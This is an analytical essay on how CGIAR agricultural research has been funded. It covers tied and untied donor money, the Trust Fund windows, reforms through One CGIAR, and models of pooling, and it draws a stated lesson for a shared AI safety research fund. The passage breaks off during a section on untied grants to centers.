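# Tied and untied donor money in the CGIAR, the One CGIAR reform, and the lesson for a shared AI safety fund

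## What the CGIAR is and the kinds of money its donors give

The CGIAR is a network of 15 international agricultural research centers, together with the governments, development banks and foundations that fund them and the committees and offices they share. It began in 1971 as the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, and the initials later became its name. The centers breed better varieties of rice, wheat, maize, potatoes, beans and other food crops. They also study livestock, fish, forests and water, advise on food policy, and train scientists from developing countries. Their genebanks, which store seeds and other plant material for breeders, hold about 700,000 samples, according to the CGIAR's report of its June 2026 council meeting. In 2023 the 12 centers that reported jointly, plus the central office, took in $870 million and employed 8,414 people, according to the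 CGIAR's financial report for that year.

Much of this work is an international public good, because many countries can use an open crop variety or a seed collection and nobody can easily charge them for it. The money therefore has to come from voluntary donors, who have views about how it should be spent. The CGIAR's donors have increasingly tied their gifts to projects they choose, and reforms since 2008 have tried to pool the money instead. Funders who set up a shared pool for AI safety research would face much the same choice between tied and pooled money, and the CGIAR has half a century of experience with it.

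### From four institutes to a club of donors

In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government started a program to raise the country's harvests. Its wheat breeders, led by Norman Borlaug, used dwarfing genes from Japan to breed short wheat with much higher yields. Farmers received it in 1961, and Mexican yields doubled within seven years. Rockefeller wanted to repeat this with rice in Asia but lacked the funds. The Ford Foundation had the funds and experience in Asian villages, but no expertise in crop science. *The CGIAR at 40* (2012), Selçuk Özgediz's official CGIAR history, traces the foundations' partnership in part to a commuter train to New York that George Harrar of Rockefeller and Forest Hill of Ford rode together every day.

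The two foundations opened the rice institute, IRRI, in the Philippines in 1960. IRRI released its first high-yielding variety, IR8, in 1966, and by the 1974–75 season high-yielding rice covered almost 30 percent of India's rice land and about 65 percent of the Philippines'. In 1966 the foundations also reorganized the Mexican program into the maize and wheat institute, CIMMYT, on the same model as IRRI. In 1967 they added two institutes for tropical farming, IITA in Nigeria and CIAT in Colombia.

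As the institutes succeeded, their costs outgrew the founders' budgets. Each foundation was giving $3 million a year, while the four institutes' core budgets came to $10 million in 1971 and were on course to reach $16 million by 1975. In October 1969 Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, wrote to the heads of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Development Programme. He proposed that the three agencies organize "a consortium, an international research fund or some other institutional mechanism" to pay for the institutes and for new ones.

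Officials spent the next year and a half arguing over what that mechanism should be, including whether donors should pool their money, which they decided against. They preferred the term "consultative group" to "consortium" because "consortium" suggested a firmer commitment. On 19 May 1971, 28 delegations met in Washington, and 17 of them said they were ready to join. They adopted a resolution on the group's aims and organization, and appointed a scientific committee. Nobody signed a treaty or agreed to pay dues. John Hannah, head of the US Agency for International Development, had said that the United States would consider paying up to a quarter of whatever the group raised, which was the nearest thing to a fixed contribution.

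The arrangement stayed that loose for decades. The World Bank's *The CGIAR at 31* (2003) found that the system had no legal personality, written charter or memorandum of understanding. Its members had rejected a proposal for a legal entity in 1999. *The World Bank, the Grant Program, and the CGIAR*, a review Anderson and Dalrymple wrote in 1998, praised the CGIAR as a remarkable case of voluntary international cooperation but also called it "a rather fragile institution, especially in its funding".

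The central office has since acquired its own legal personality, but the donors' commitments remain voluntary. Each donor promises only what it puts in its own contribution agreement, and it can still withdraw. Under the World Bank's *Contribution Agreement* (2010) with Sida, the Swedish aid agency, a donor that gives 180 days' notice can take back its share of any money the fund has not yet allocated.

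### The founding principles

Özgediz's CGIAR history gives four founding principles. (The World Bank's evaluators counted six, adding the system's informal status and its non-political character.)

Donor sovereignty meant that each donor decided what to fund by its own policies and judgment. The system imposed no quotas, collected no overhead and pooled no money. Özgediz, who observed the CGIAR firsthand for 27 years, thinks this freedom was a large part of the CGIAR's appeal to aid agencies.

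Each center was autonomous, with its own international legal standing and board. Each also had to raise its own money, and the centers competed hard for the same few donors.

The Group made decisions by consensus, which in the World Bank evaluators' view gave every member a veto. A donor that liked choosing its own projects could therefore block any rule against doing so.

The Technical Advisory Committee provided independent technical advice. Its members were scientists from rich and poor countries who served as individuals rather than as delegates. The committee recommended which crops and regions deserved research and which new centers the donors should back. It deliberated slowly, considering aquaculture eleven times and the water buffalo seven times between 1971 and 1976.

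The first and last of these principles conflict, because the scientists could rank the work but the donors were free to ignore the ranking. The committee's advice had some force because the World Bank used its own untied grant for gap-filling, which meant topping up agreed priorities where other donors' gifts fell short. The Bank stopped gap-filling after a funding crisis in 1993 and 1994.

### One gift of $1 million, by five routes

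Untied money, which accountants call unrestricted, is a contribution the recipient may spend on its own priorities. Tied money, also called restricted or earmarked, must go to a project, program, place or institution that the donor names. In practice, donors restrict their money to varying degrees. Since 2010 they have been able to pay into a common fund, the CGIAR Trust Fund, which the World Bank holds as trustee. The fund has three accounts, known as windows. Donors can also pay a center directly.

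**An untied grant to a center.** The ministry sends the money to IRRI without saying how to use it, and IRRI's managers and board decide. They might repair a seed store, keep a breeder on the payroll between projects, or try an idea that no donor has asked for. Grants like this were the "core" money of the old system. Under present rules, IRRI would owe $20,000 of the gift toward the CGIAR's central costs, because a 2 percent charge applies to nearly all contributions, whatever their route. The CGIAR was founded on a promise of no overhead, and this charge is the closest it has come to collecting dues.

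Under **Window 1**, the ministry pays the World Bank and names no center or program. The Bank deducts the 2 percent and adds the remaining $980,000 to the money for the whole research portfolio. The funders decide together how to divide it through what is now called the CGIAR Council, where developing regions also have seats. IRRI may get some of the ministry's money or none. This is the least tied way for a donor to give, but IRRI has less freedom with the money than with the direct grant, because it arrives as the budget of a program that the council has already approved.

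Donors have not had to use Window 1 in that pure form. For the budget years 2022 to 2024, a CGIAR procedure let donors pay into Window 1 and still choose which work to fund (CGIAR 2022). The ministry would have filled in a form listing each research initiative and its budget, and could have assigned its whole contribution to the genebanks, which had a target of $24.9 million for 2022. It would also have been asked for a second choice, in case other donors had already fully funded the first. The choice did not appear in the donor's legal agreement with the World Bank, so the ministry's money would formally have been an ordinary Window 1 contribution. The procedure described all such money as "Unrestricted Funding".

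Under **Window 2**, the donor picks one research program from a list approved by the council, and the money must go to that program. If the ministry had chosen the Global Rice Science Partnership, one of the first such programs, its $980,000 would have joined a budget of about $100 million a year. The council also caps how much each program can receive. Under the World Bank agreement of 2010, when gifts to a program exceeded its approved budget, the trustee moved the excess into Window 1 unless the donor had asked for it back. The CGIAR replaced Window 2 with designated gifts within Window 1 at the start of 2022, then brought Window 2 back for the 2025 budget. It usually reports Windows 1 and 2 together as "pooled" money, though a Window 2 gift is tied to a program.

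**Window 3.** The fund's designers originally planned two windows. They added a third, due for review after two years, because donors wanted to send money through the fund to a center of their choice. Window 3 is still open, and the council has no say in how its money is divided.

Window 3 gifts have become more tied over time. In 2010 Sida put its entire 63.3 million kronor contribution into Window 3 and split it among 15 centers. IRRI's share was 3.7 million kronor, or 3,626,000 after the 2 percent was deducted. Under the agreement, neither Sida nor the fund's council could direct how a center used Window 3 money within the research programs, so it was very close to an old-fashioned core grant. By 2019 CGIAR's *Financial highlights* described the same window as money for projects "defined by the Funders themselves". Today the ministry would sign a side agreement with IRRI, which would receive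 $980,000 tied to a project. Under CGIAR guidance (2022), the ministry could add its own terms as long as they did not contradict the standard ones.

In a **bilateral project**, the ministry skips the Trust Fund and contracts with IRRI directly, usually for a defined piece of work, such as a set number of field trials in certain districts by a certain date. The ministry and IRRI negotiate the content while the ministry holds the money. IRRI must still send the central office its $20,000, which it can bill to the ministry or take from its own funds. A scientist at IRRI may notice little difference between a bilateral project and a Window 3 project, since the two differ mostly in who holds the money before it reaches IRRI and whose standard terms apply.

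### Two measures that do not join

It is hard to tell from the records whether CGIAR money has become more tied since the 1970s, because the usual way of dividing it changed. Up to the reform of 2008 to 2010, the usual split was between restricted and unrestricted funding. World Bank evaluators reported that the restricted share rose from 36 percent in 1992 to 57 percent in 2001. Since the Trust Fund opened, the usual split has been by window, with 22 percent coming through Windows 1 and 2 in 2019. Because the categories differ, comparing that figure with the 43 percent that was unrestricted in 2001 does not show that untied money halved.

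It may have, but these two figures cannot show it, because they measure different things. The older measure is based on whether the donor attached conditions, and the newer one on which account the money passed through. An untied grant paid straight to IRRI was unrestricted under the old measure but is bilateral under the new one, in the same column as the most tightly specified project, so the newer figures overstate how much money is tied. Window 2 gifts, and Window 1 gifts for a chosen initiative, cause the opposite error, since they count as pooled money although the donor picked the work. The published shares alone don't show which error is larger. Trends are therefore reliable only within one measure, and a long series that joins the two without comment is not evidence of a trend.

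The CGIAR uses the word "unrestricted" inconsistently. It applies the word to Window 1 on its Trust Fund web page, but in a 2023 paper on its funding model it wrote, "There is no unrestricted funding". It called this atypical for an organization of its size and listed costs it could not reliably meet as a result, including exploratory research, capital investment and its own reorganization.

The CGIAR's accounts support the paper. The central office's audited accounts for 2024 list all $57 million of revenue from Windows 1 and 2 as restricted. The only grant money they list as unrestricted is $49,000 in bilateral grants. AfricaRice, the rice center for Africa, also booked its Window 1 and 2 money for 2023 as restricted, according to its *Financial statements presented according IFRS*.

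Both usages are reasonable. Funders call money unrestricted when no single funder has chosen its use, while auditors do so only when the organization that receives it can spend it as it likes. Window 1 money doesn't meet the auditors' definition, because a council of funders decides what it is for before it reaches a center. From here on, "untied" is used in the auditors' sense, and Window 1 counts as the closest thing to untied money that the CGIAR now has on any scale.

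### The reforms by date

A first round of reforms in 2001 introduced the Challenge Programs. In 2008 the members approved the "New CGIAR", and in 2010 the Trust Fund and the Consortium of centers began work. The System Council first met in July 2016, as part of a reform that replaced the Fund Council and the Consortium Board (IISD, 2016). The council approved One CGIAR in November 2019, and the research Initiatives started in January 2022. The Integrated Partnership Board replaced the System Board on 1 October 2024. On 15 June 2026 the CGIAR installed a new CGIAR Board (CGIAR, 2026), and the System Council was renamed the CGIAR Council.

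## The case for pooling money and letting scientists set priorities

The idea of pooling the CGIAR's money is older than the Trust Fund. In 2003 a team of evaluators at the World Bank, led by the economist Uma Lele, concluded that donors' preferences largely decided where the money went. They thought the CGIAR was moving away from research that helps many countries and toward local services. They wrote that the interests of a global organization's members, even added together, "need not define a global public good". They wanted donors to give more untied money, and they wanted independent scientists to set the priorities for it.

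Beintema and Echeverría later made the same case in *Evolution of CGIAR Funding* (2020), calling systemwide and medium-term money "clearly the most important type of funding" for a body that aims at long-term results. The CGIAR also set up a group to attract more pooled money. According to Mendes (2025), in *Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)*, the group wanted the CGIAR to present such money, especially Window 1, as "indispensable to CGIAR's mission".

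Most of these people had a stake in how the CGIAR was funded. Echeverría worked at the CGIAR's food policy center when the 2020 paper came out, and later sat on the working group for the Gates Foundation. Mendes runs finance at the central office, which has drawn on Window 1 for its own costs. The World Bank was the largest source of untied money in 2001. The argument could still be right, and it has four parts.

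### Why shared research runs short of money

**Benefits cross borders.** A country that paid nothing can still use the results, so each government is tempted to free ride by letting others pay. A national government can solve this problem by taxing everyone. No authority above governments can do the same for the world, as Sagasti and Timmer (2008) point out in *An Approach to the CGIAR as a Provider of International Public Goods*.

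Rich countries benefit too. *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020) cites a 1996 estimate that US gains from CGIAR wheat and rice varieties were large enough to cover the costs of the entire CGIAR. This supports the claim that the benefits cross borders, but it also suggests that free riding is an incomplete explanation, because on that estimate the United States could have paid for the whole system alone and still come out ahead.

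Breeding also gets cheaper per country as more countries use the results. The World Bank evaluators contrasted it with research on soils, water and farming systems, whose findings often apply only where the work was done. They conceded that few goods are pure global public goods. A bag of seed runs out, and patents or hybrid varieties can keep users out. Sagasti and Timmer also noted that not everything the CGIAR did qualified. The argument for pooling therefore covers breeding, seed collections and other widely useful research, but not a field trial that matters to two districts. The evaluators would have left such a trial to national governments once they had the capacity to run it.

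**Agricultural research is slow.** Alston and colleagues call it "slow magic" because its benefits take years to begin and then continue for decades. Beintema and Echeverría worried that projects shorter than three years had become the norm. A breeder funded by such grants must find new money several times before a variety reaches farmers.

Untied money was not necessarily steadier than tied money, though. The World Bank evaluators noted that donors often committed money to tied projects for several years but seldom did so for untied money. A center could know a project's budget three years ahead but its core budget only one year ahead. Research is slow, which is a good reason for long commitments, but this favors pooled money only if donors also commit to the pool for longer.

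**Shared assets lack a sponsor.** Breeders everywhere use the genebanks, but no single project needs them enough to pay for their upkeep. The evaluators found that the genebanks had suffered from underfunding. Untied money paid for their running costs, along with centers' overheads and longer-term research. In 2001, three donors provided about 60 percent of this untied money. According to CGIAR's *Inception Report Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)* (2025), staff were still trying to identify which shared assets were at risk for lack of long-term funding.

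Pooling is one remedy for this, but donors who care about seeds can also tie money to them. By November 2002, a separate trust for genebanks had commitments of $60 million toward an endowment of $260 million. Current Window 2 rules also let donors assign a whole gift to genebanks, whereas a donor who picks any other single area of work must give an equal amount more broadly.

**Small grants cost more to run.** Each needs its own proposal, budget, accounts and report. The evaluators wrote that centers had come to spend more time on donors' requirements and less on research. They did not estimate how much time was lost, so this is the hardest part of the argument to weigh.

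Donors also free ride on the CGIAR's central costs. In May 2025 the working group noted that the 2 percent charge on contributions did not cover these costs and that Window 1 was filling the gap. So the donors who tied their money least were paying extra for offices that served everyone.

### Four donors with $10 million each

Donors who each choose sensibly can end up funding research that they would not have chosen together. In a simple example, four donors have $10 million each. Each donor can spend its money on a regional project worth 12 to itself and nothing to the others, or on shared breeding worth 5 to each of the four, for a total of 20. The table shows the value one donor receives, depending on what the other three do.

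| Other donors paying for breeding | This donor funds its own project | This donor pays for breeding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 |
| One | 17 | 10 |
| Two | 22 | 15 |
| Three | 27 | 20 |

In every row, the donor gets 7 more by funding its own project, because paying for breeding means giving up 12 to gain 5. All four donors reason this way, so each funds its own project and gets 12, for a total of 48. If all four paid for breeding, each would get 20, for a total of 80.

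A binding agreement would help, but better information would not, since a donor can understand the whole table and still prefer its own project. Suppose the pledges take effect only if all four donors sign. A donor who signs gets 20. A donor who refuses gets 12, because the pool collapses, and can no longer get 27 by free riding. The World Bank evaluators used the same theory, from the economist Mancur Olson, to explain why the centers rarely merged. In their survey, 79 percent of respondents favored consolidation, yet donors, boards and host countries each resisted it for "their" center.

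The same trap arises for any value between 3 and 12 per donor, not just 5. Below 3, the four donors' gains from breeding add up to less than 12, so the regional projects are the better use of the money. Above 12, each donor would pay for breeding without being asked.

The example also assumes that the regional projects help nobody else, that the pool costs nothing to run, and that its managers spend the money on breeding. It counts what the research is worth to donors, which may differ from what it is worth to farmers. Finally, it assumes that donors would give the same $10 million either way. The evaluators themselves doubted this last assumption, acknowledging that the money donors gave for policy and environmental research might never have gone to breeding.

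In the example above, the donors agree on what shared breeding is worth. Suppose instead that two of them value each $10 million of breeding at 8 and the other two value it at 2. Full pooling still produces a total of 80, more than separate projects would, but the enthusiasts now get 32 each and the skeptics get 8. The skeptics would get 12 each from their own projects, so they have no reason to sign.

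Real donors have disagreed in this way. The evaluators reported that breeding had become unpopular in some donor countries, where people believed that the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops from the 1960s, had enriched the rich and damaged the environment. Even people who favor less restricted money disagree about what counts as a distortion. Beintema and Echeverría regretted the growing concentration on Africa because it reduced the benefits to other regions. Alston and colleagues thought the shift toward low-income countries with little research capacity was appropriate. A committee of the World Bank's executive directors also wanted less restricted funding, but in 2003 it cited a priority on Africa as an example of a donor requirement that might be perfectly consistent with development needs.

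### Why scientists, and what the evaluators recommended

Someone has to decide between such views when money is pooled, and the evaluators wanted independent scientists to do it. They gave climate change as an example. The CGIAR could study how rice fields might store more carbon, which would help the whole world a little, or how poor farmers could cope with hotter and drier seasons. Both could be excellent science, so reviewers who check each proposal for quality would pass both. Somebody still has to decide which the CGIAR is better placed to do and which would do more for the poor. The evaluators found the CGIAR's climate priorities confused and suspected that donor fashions had influenced them.

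Insiders gave this idea only moderate support. The evaluators sent a questionnaire to 235 people in and around the CGIAR, and a third replied. Of those, 54 percent said a science council should lead in setting priorities for the whole system, and 30 percent disagreed. Half of the respondents also thought the scientific quality of the existing advisory committee had declined.

The evaluators asked the World Bank to lead a high-level effort to persuade donors to reverse the rise in tied funding, with clear targets for a larger untied share. They wanted a strong Science Council with the authority and resources to set priorities and monitor how the CGIAR spent its money. They also urged the Bank to stop matching, the method it had adopted after the funding crisis of 1993 and 1994.

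Matching means adding money to each project in proportion to what other donors gave it. Suppose the scientists want $10 million for breeding and $4 million for a regional project, but donors have given $6 million for breeding and $8 million for the regional project. If the World Bank had $4 million and used it to fill gaps, all of it would go to breeding, which would meet the scientists' target. Under matching, about $1.7 million would go to breeding and $2.3 million to the regional project, which already had twice what the scientists wanted. The Bank's money was untied, but matching divided it according to other donors' tied grants. Untied money therefore gives scientists control only if its donor follows their priorities.

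The evaluators did not ask donors to stop tying money altogether. They also doubted that the planned Science Council would do what they wanted, since it would mainly check the quality of research and have little say over budgets.

The Bank's managers accepted most of the recommendations. They agreed that tied projects had diverted some centers from their core research, but thought it too sweeping to call the CGIAR "less focused". They said it had taken on work on natural resources on the advice of several expert panels and with donors' full support. By their account, some of the change that the evaluators blamed on donors was a deliberate decision that scientists had helped to make. The managers also agreed to press donors to reconsider creating a single legal entity to provide central oversight and allocate funds.

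### Returns of about 10 to 1

Supporters of more money for the CGIAR can point to high returns. Alston and colleagues estimated that it had spent about $60 billion in present value over five decades and had produced benefits worth roughly ten times as much, a figure they reached in three ways.

They began by collecting published estimates of the returns to CGIAR research and converting them to ratios of benefits to costs, which gave 203 ratios from 78 studies. The median was 9.5 and the mean 26.3, so a few very high ratios pulled up the average. A statistical model that allowed for differences between studies and also included research by developing countries' own institutes predicted a ratio of 10.4.

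Collections like this may leave out failures, because researchers prefer to evaluate projects that worked. The second method addresses this by comparing the gains from a few big successes with the total cost of the research. Nine large studies of improved crops reported benefits of $1,783 billion. Alston and colleagues assumed that a quarter of this was due to the CGIAR and the rest to national institutes and others. That quarter was 10 times the cost of the centers involved and still 7.5 times the cost of the whole CGIAR. Both ratios would change in proportion to the assumed share.

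The third method started from the growth of farm productivity across the developing world. If research by the CGIAR and national institutes caused half of that growth, it returned $9.60 for every dollar spent. This is a useful plausibility check, but it cannot separate the CGIAR's contribution from that of its partners.

The three methods make a strong case that the research was worth far more than it cost. They provide much less evidence on how donors should pay for it, because none of them compares tied money with untied money. The history gives only limited support for untied money. Untied money made up about 80 percent of the total in 1971 and about half in 2000, and many of the great crop successes date from the early years, but the early centers also had the easiest gains to make, and a project's age is a poor guide to how its donor paid. Some tied projects also did well. IRRI could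 use a 1965 US grant only to develop farm machinery, and Warren Baum, an early CGIAR chairman, described the grant as highly successful.

National institutes had a median ratio of 8.3, and Alston and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the institutes' returns and the CGIAR's. Governments paid for much of that national research for their own farmers, without an international pool, which makes it harder to credit pooling for the CGIAR's returns. Alston and colleagues warn against concluding that national research could replace the CGIAR, because the two usually worked together and each made the other more productive. That is a good reason to fund both, but it doesn't settle how donors should fund either.

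Almost all the estimates concern crops, so they cannot show whether the same returns hold for policy, forests or water. If anything, they support funding crop research more than they support pooling money. A donor convinced by them could put everything into Window 1 and hope that the council chose crop breeding, but only tying the gift to crop breeding would guarantee it.

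## The case for letting donors choose what they fund

The CGIAR's donors, like many others, want a say over their money. Governments tied almost none of what they gave to international development organizations in 1990 and about half by 2020, according to *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023). The practice spread this far among governments that disagree about much else, so they probably have reasons for it beyond vanity.

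### What a ministry has to show at home

Aid ministers spend public money, and parliaments, auditors and evaluators have watched aid more closely since the Cold War ended, as Heinzel and colleagues describe. Governments have in turn demanded detailed accounts and results from the organisations they fund. A tied gift makes those demands easier to meet because the minister can name the project it funded. Once a ministry's $5 million has been pooled with other donors' money in Window 1, nobody can say which seeds or field trials it paid for.

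Aid also became harder to defend when the end of the Cold War removed the main strategic reason for it, as *The rise of multi-bi aid and the proliferation of trust funds* (Reinsberg, Michaelowa and Eichenauer, 2014) recounts. Tying let governments put their name on results and link aid to trade or migration, issues voters cared about. But in a survey of aid agencies cited in the paper, the most common reason for tying money was to gain influence over the organization that received it.

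The CGIAR's funders had similar reasons. *Improving System Financing Modalities* (2017), a paper by CGIAR's central office, reports that some funders found it hard to link pooled money to particular work or to feel "ownership" of it. Some also thought that the parts of a research program differed in quality, and wanted to back the better ones. They could not do so through the pool at the time, because Window 2 let them choose a program but not one of its components. A program was expected to cost $350 million on average over its lifetime, while a component averaged $80 million.

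Donors also have reason to distrust a pool's managers. The staff of an international organization know far more about its work than its donors do, and can steer donors toward what the staff prefer. When many donors govern together, they may never agree on how to correct the staff. A donor with its own contract can set terms without needing the other donors to agree.

Most of this argument supports good reporting more than it supports letting donors choose projects. A parliament can find out what a pool achieved if the pool publishes its results and lets auditors in. Accountability requires tying only if voters will pay for a named project but not for a share of a common one. The case for tying then depends on how much money donors would give without it.

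### When the council is wrong

If the CGIAR's council overlooks a promising line of research, that research gets no money from the pool, but a donor with its own budget can still fund it. Suppose a council overlooks a good idea 30 percent of the time, and three donors with worse judgment each overlook it 50 percent of the time. If the donors judge independently, all three overlook it only 12.5 percent of the time.

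The same arithmetic also makes them wasteful. If each donor has a one-in-five chance of backing a given bad idea, there is about an even chance that at least one will. That may be worthwhile for research, because a few very large successes raised the average return on the CGIAR's work, and missing one of those could lose far more than several failed projects would waste.

Donors have used tied money to get around boards. The World Bank can deal only with its member governments, so the West Bank and Gaza could not receive its core funds, but donors could use separate trust funds instead. Nordic governments set up a $20 million fund to bring human rights into the Bank's projects, a subject on which its members sometimes disagreed. The fund did not need the board's approval, although the Nordic director asked the other directors whether they objected. As Reinsberg and colleagues point out, a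 board may have good reasons for staying out of something, in which case donors who fund it anyway are undoing a sound decision.

The argument is weakest in assuming that donors act independently. In 2015 at least 43 donors gave bilateral money to the CGIAR, in fairly similar amounts, but two donors supplied 80 percent of Window 3, according to CGIAR. Two donors can't check each other much, especially if they follow the same fashions. Competition for donors' money doesn't reliably improve the recipients either. Reinsberg and colleagues cite one UN evaluation that reported gains in efficiency, but most of the studies they reviewed found duplication and internal conflict.

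### When a condition is good policy

The World Bank's executive directors accepted that a priority on Africa could be reasonable, and they distinguished such donor "requirements" from "restricted funding" as the CGIAR's accounts defined it. The accounts recorded whether a donor had attached conditions, but not whether the conditions were sensible. Scientists can still choose the crop, the method and the site under a priority on Africa, but not under a contract for six field trials in one district.

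Reinsberg and colleagues have since coded gifts by how tightly they are tied. A gift for a region or sector is softly tied, while a gift for one country or a named project is tightly tied. *The BMZ's Multilateral Engagement* (Heucher, Ihl and Reinstädtler, 2025) used this distinction to advise Germany's aid ministry. It recommended that the ministry provide stable untied funding, do less tight earmarking, and use its remaining earmarks to strengthen organizations' own mandates.

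By this standard a priority on Africa is a mild condition, though it still takes money away from somewhere else.

The Bank's managers had a different defense, that expert panels had urged the CGIAR to work on natural resources. The managers dated that decision to 12 to 15 years before 2003. According to the World Bank evaluators' figures, most of the rise in tied money came after 1998, so it could hardly have caused the decision. Donors could still have paid for more of this work than the experts wanted. The evaluators thought donor sovereignty had created "a chaotic marketplace", but they granted that it had broadened the CGIAR's political support.

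### Gifts with a shared and a private benefit

The four-donor example in the previous section assumed that donors would give the same amount whatever the rules. Economists drop this assumption in the joint-products model, where a gift yields both a shared benefit and a private benefit that only the giver gets. For an aid ministry, the private benefit might be credit with voters or progress on a problem its minister cares about.

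Suppose ten donors have $10 million each. An untied gift of $10 million produces a shared benefit of 40, or 4 for each donor. A tied gift produces 20, or 2 for each, because the donor picks work that is useful to fewer countries. Spending the money on something else is worth 10 to the donor. Some donors will give untied money because they take pride in it, while others are reluctant because they get little credit for it. The table shows what each choice is worth to the donor who makes it, with the shared benefit first and the private benefit second.

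| Use of the $10 million | Reluctant donor | Willing donor |
|---|---|---|
| Spend it on something else | 10 | 10 |
| Untied gift | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Tied gift | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 + 11 = 13 |

If the rules allow tied gifts as well as untied ones, all ten donors give, including the reluctant ones who would otherwise spend their money elsewhere. But all ten then tie their gifts, including the donors who would have given untied money if that were the only option.

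With six reluctant donors and four willing ones, letting donors tie their money raises total giving from $40 million to $100 million. The shared benefit rises from 160 to 200, even though nobody gives untied money any more. With four reluctant donors and six willing ones, total giving still rises, from $60 million to $100 million, but the shared benefit falls from 240 to 200. Every donor is then worse off than under a ban on tying, even counting its private benefit.

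The outcome depends on how much of the tied money is new. Let N be the new money that tying brings in, S the money that donors would otherwise have given untied, and v the value of a tied dollar as a fraction of an untied one. Allowing ties increases the shared benefit when v(N + S) > S, or

v > S / (N + S).

Tying helps only if the value of a tied dollar, as a fraction of an untied dollar's, is greater than the share of tied money that would have come untied anyway. In the example, a tied dollar is worth half as much as an untied one (v = 0.5). The share is 40 percent with four willing donors, so tying helps, and 60 percent with six, so tying does harm.

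### How much of the money is new

Reinsberg and colleagues tried to find out using OECD records of aid projects from 1990 to 2012. The records often omitted or misidentified the organization that had received the money, so the team corrected them using the project descriptions. They concluded from simple statistical tests that tied gifts brought in additional money. Eichenauer and Reinsberg (2017), in *What determines earmarked funding to international development organizations?*, called this a first analysis and wanted more refined work on individual donors and organizations.

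Later figures fit the same conclusion. Between 2013 and 2022, rich governments' untied contributions to multilateral organizations rose from $40 billion to $51 billion a year, after inflation, while their tied contributions rose from $19 billion to $48 billion (Ihl, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *The Effectiveness of Core and Earmarked Funding in Multilateral Development Cooperation*). Heinzel and colleagues judged from figures going back to 1990 that tied money had mainly added to untied money rather than replaced it.

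These totals don't show what donors would have done if they had been unable to tie their money. Untied giving might have grown faster. *The Proliferation of Multilateral Funds* (Hug, Michaelowa and colleagues, 2014) summarizes a game-theoretic model by Vera Eichenauer and Simon Hug in which the option to tie reduces untied contributions. The model is consistent with the statistical finding, because in its ten-donor example total giving rises while untied giving disappears. Worldwide totals also don't establish what happened in the CGIAR, where pooled money fell after 2014.

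Tied money may also add to an organization's budget without adding to total aid. Eichenauer and Reinsberg found that tied and bilateral aid went to the same recipient countries, although donors told researchers that they used the two for different purposes. Some tied money may therefore be bilateral aid that donors sent through an organization instead. A research center gains either way, but the world gains less if a ministry cut something else useful to pay for the gift.

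### What tying does to the work and its cost

Heinzel and colleagues compared 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other development organizations approved between 1990 and 2020. Each organization's evaluators had rated how well it did its own part of each project, and the researchers converted the ratings to a six-point scale. After adjusting for differences between countries, sectors and years, they found that projects with tied money scored only about 0.06 points lower.

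The comparison might have been unfair, because donors may fund weak pet projects. When the researchers used a second method to correct for this, the gap at the World Bank grew to almost half a point. In the simpler comparison, the gap was statistically significant at only two of the five organizations, the World Bank and the African Development Bank. The result also did not hold when the researchers measured project outcomes instead of the organization's own performance.

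The effect on costs was clearer. The World Bank spent about 1.5 times as much supervising a project with tied money as it did supervising a comparable one without it.

Tying may also weaken the organization as a whole. In *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024) used 64 assessments of 32 organizations by a network of governments. Organizations with a larger tied share had weaker planning, management and learning, but no worse results. One likely reason is the work of reporting to individual donors, for whom the World Health Organization wrote 2,301 interim and 699 final reports in 2016.

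Although the two studies did not find an effect on results, Ihl and colleagues reviewed 36 publications and judged that untied money generally produced better project outcomes. But they also found that tied money can give organizations flexibility in a crisis and, under some conditions, reduce their administrative work. They found little evidence on how tying affects the multilateral system as a whole.

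These studies leave v largely unknown, because a project can meet its own objectives and still be a poor choice. A well-run field trial that matters to only two districts would score well even if the same money could have done much more in a breeding program. The studies also cover development projects and agencies but little research, where a donor's choice of topic may matter more.

### When every donor pleads necessity

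Any donor can say that its parliament requires it to tie its money, and it loses nothing by saying so. If a pool makes exceptions for donors that have to tie, every donor will say it has to.

There is some reason to doubt them. Between 2006 and 2012, Canada gave almost a quarter of its aid as tied money to international organizations, while Korea gave 3 percent, according to Eichenauer and Reinsberg. Both countries have parliaments, so the gap suggests that governments have some choice, although Korea's low figure may reflect a preference for bilateral aid rather than a willingness to pool its money.

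Donors also influence each other. *How earmarking has become self-perpetuating in UN development co-operation*, which draws on 65 interviews with UN staff and donor representatives, attributes the recent rise in earmarking partly to a breakdown in collective action and a change in what donors consider appropriate. Even Sweden and Germany, both strong supporters of the UN, tied more of their money. CGIAR acknowledged in its 2017 paper that some funders reported being encouraged to tie their money by people inside the system.

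A pool can charge donors for tying their gifts, so it does not have to work out which donors are sincere. In the ten-donor example, a reluctant donor values a tied gift at 2 more than its next best option, and a willing donor at only 1 more. Suppose the pool adds a charge of $1.5 million to each tied gift to cover the extra cost of running it. Donors value that money at 1.5 in other uses, so reluctant donors still tie, while willing donors go back to untied gifts. With four reluctant donors and six willing ones, the shared benefit is 320 with the charge, compared with 240 if the pool bans tying and 200 if it allows tying without a charge. The charge works only if donors who cannot give untied money want to tie more strongly than the others do, and those donors will leave if it is too high.

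In 2015 the CGIAR's centers did roughly the opposite. They recovered overhead at an average rate of 12 percent on Window 3 and bilateral money, although their overhead averaged 15 percent. Many people in the system believed that pooled money covered the difference. OECD's *Multilateral development finance brief 2020* (2020) describes a similar subsidy across the multilateral system, where untied contributions help pay for other donors' bilateral purposes.

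## The case for untied money that goes to the centers and not to a central pool

Donors can untie their money without pooling it by sending untied grants straight to the centers. People who favor this agree with the World Bank's evaluators that tied projects have hurt the research, but they think a central pool adds its own costs and politics.

The fullest recent statement of their view is the Crawford Fund's *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026). The fund, which promotes Australian support for agricultural research abroad, produced the report with a US group, the Food Security Leadership Council. The council's head, Cary Fowler, and the fund's head, Shaun Coffey, write in the foreword that they have defended the centers for half a century.

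### A target of 75 percent

Fowler and Coffey ask every donor to give at least 75 percent of its regular CGIAR research contributions as general support, either to the whole system or to a center. If a donor must tie its money for political reasons, they would rather it fund an established program than a narrow project.

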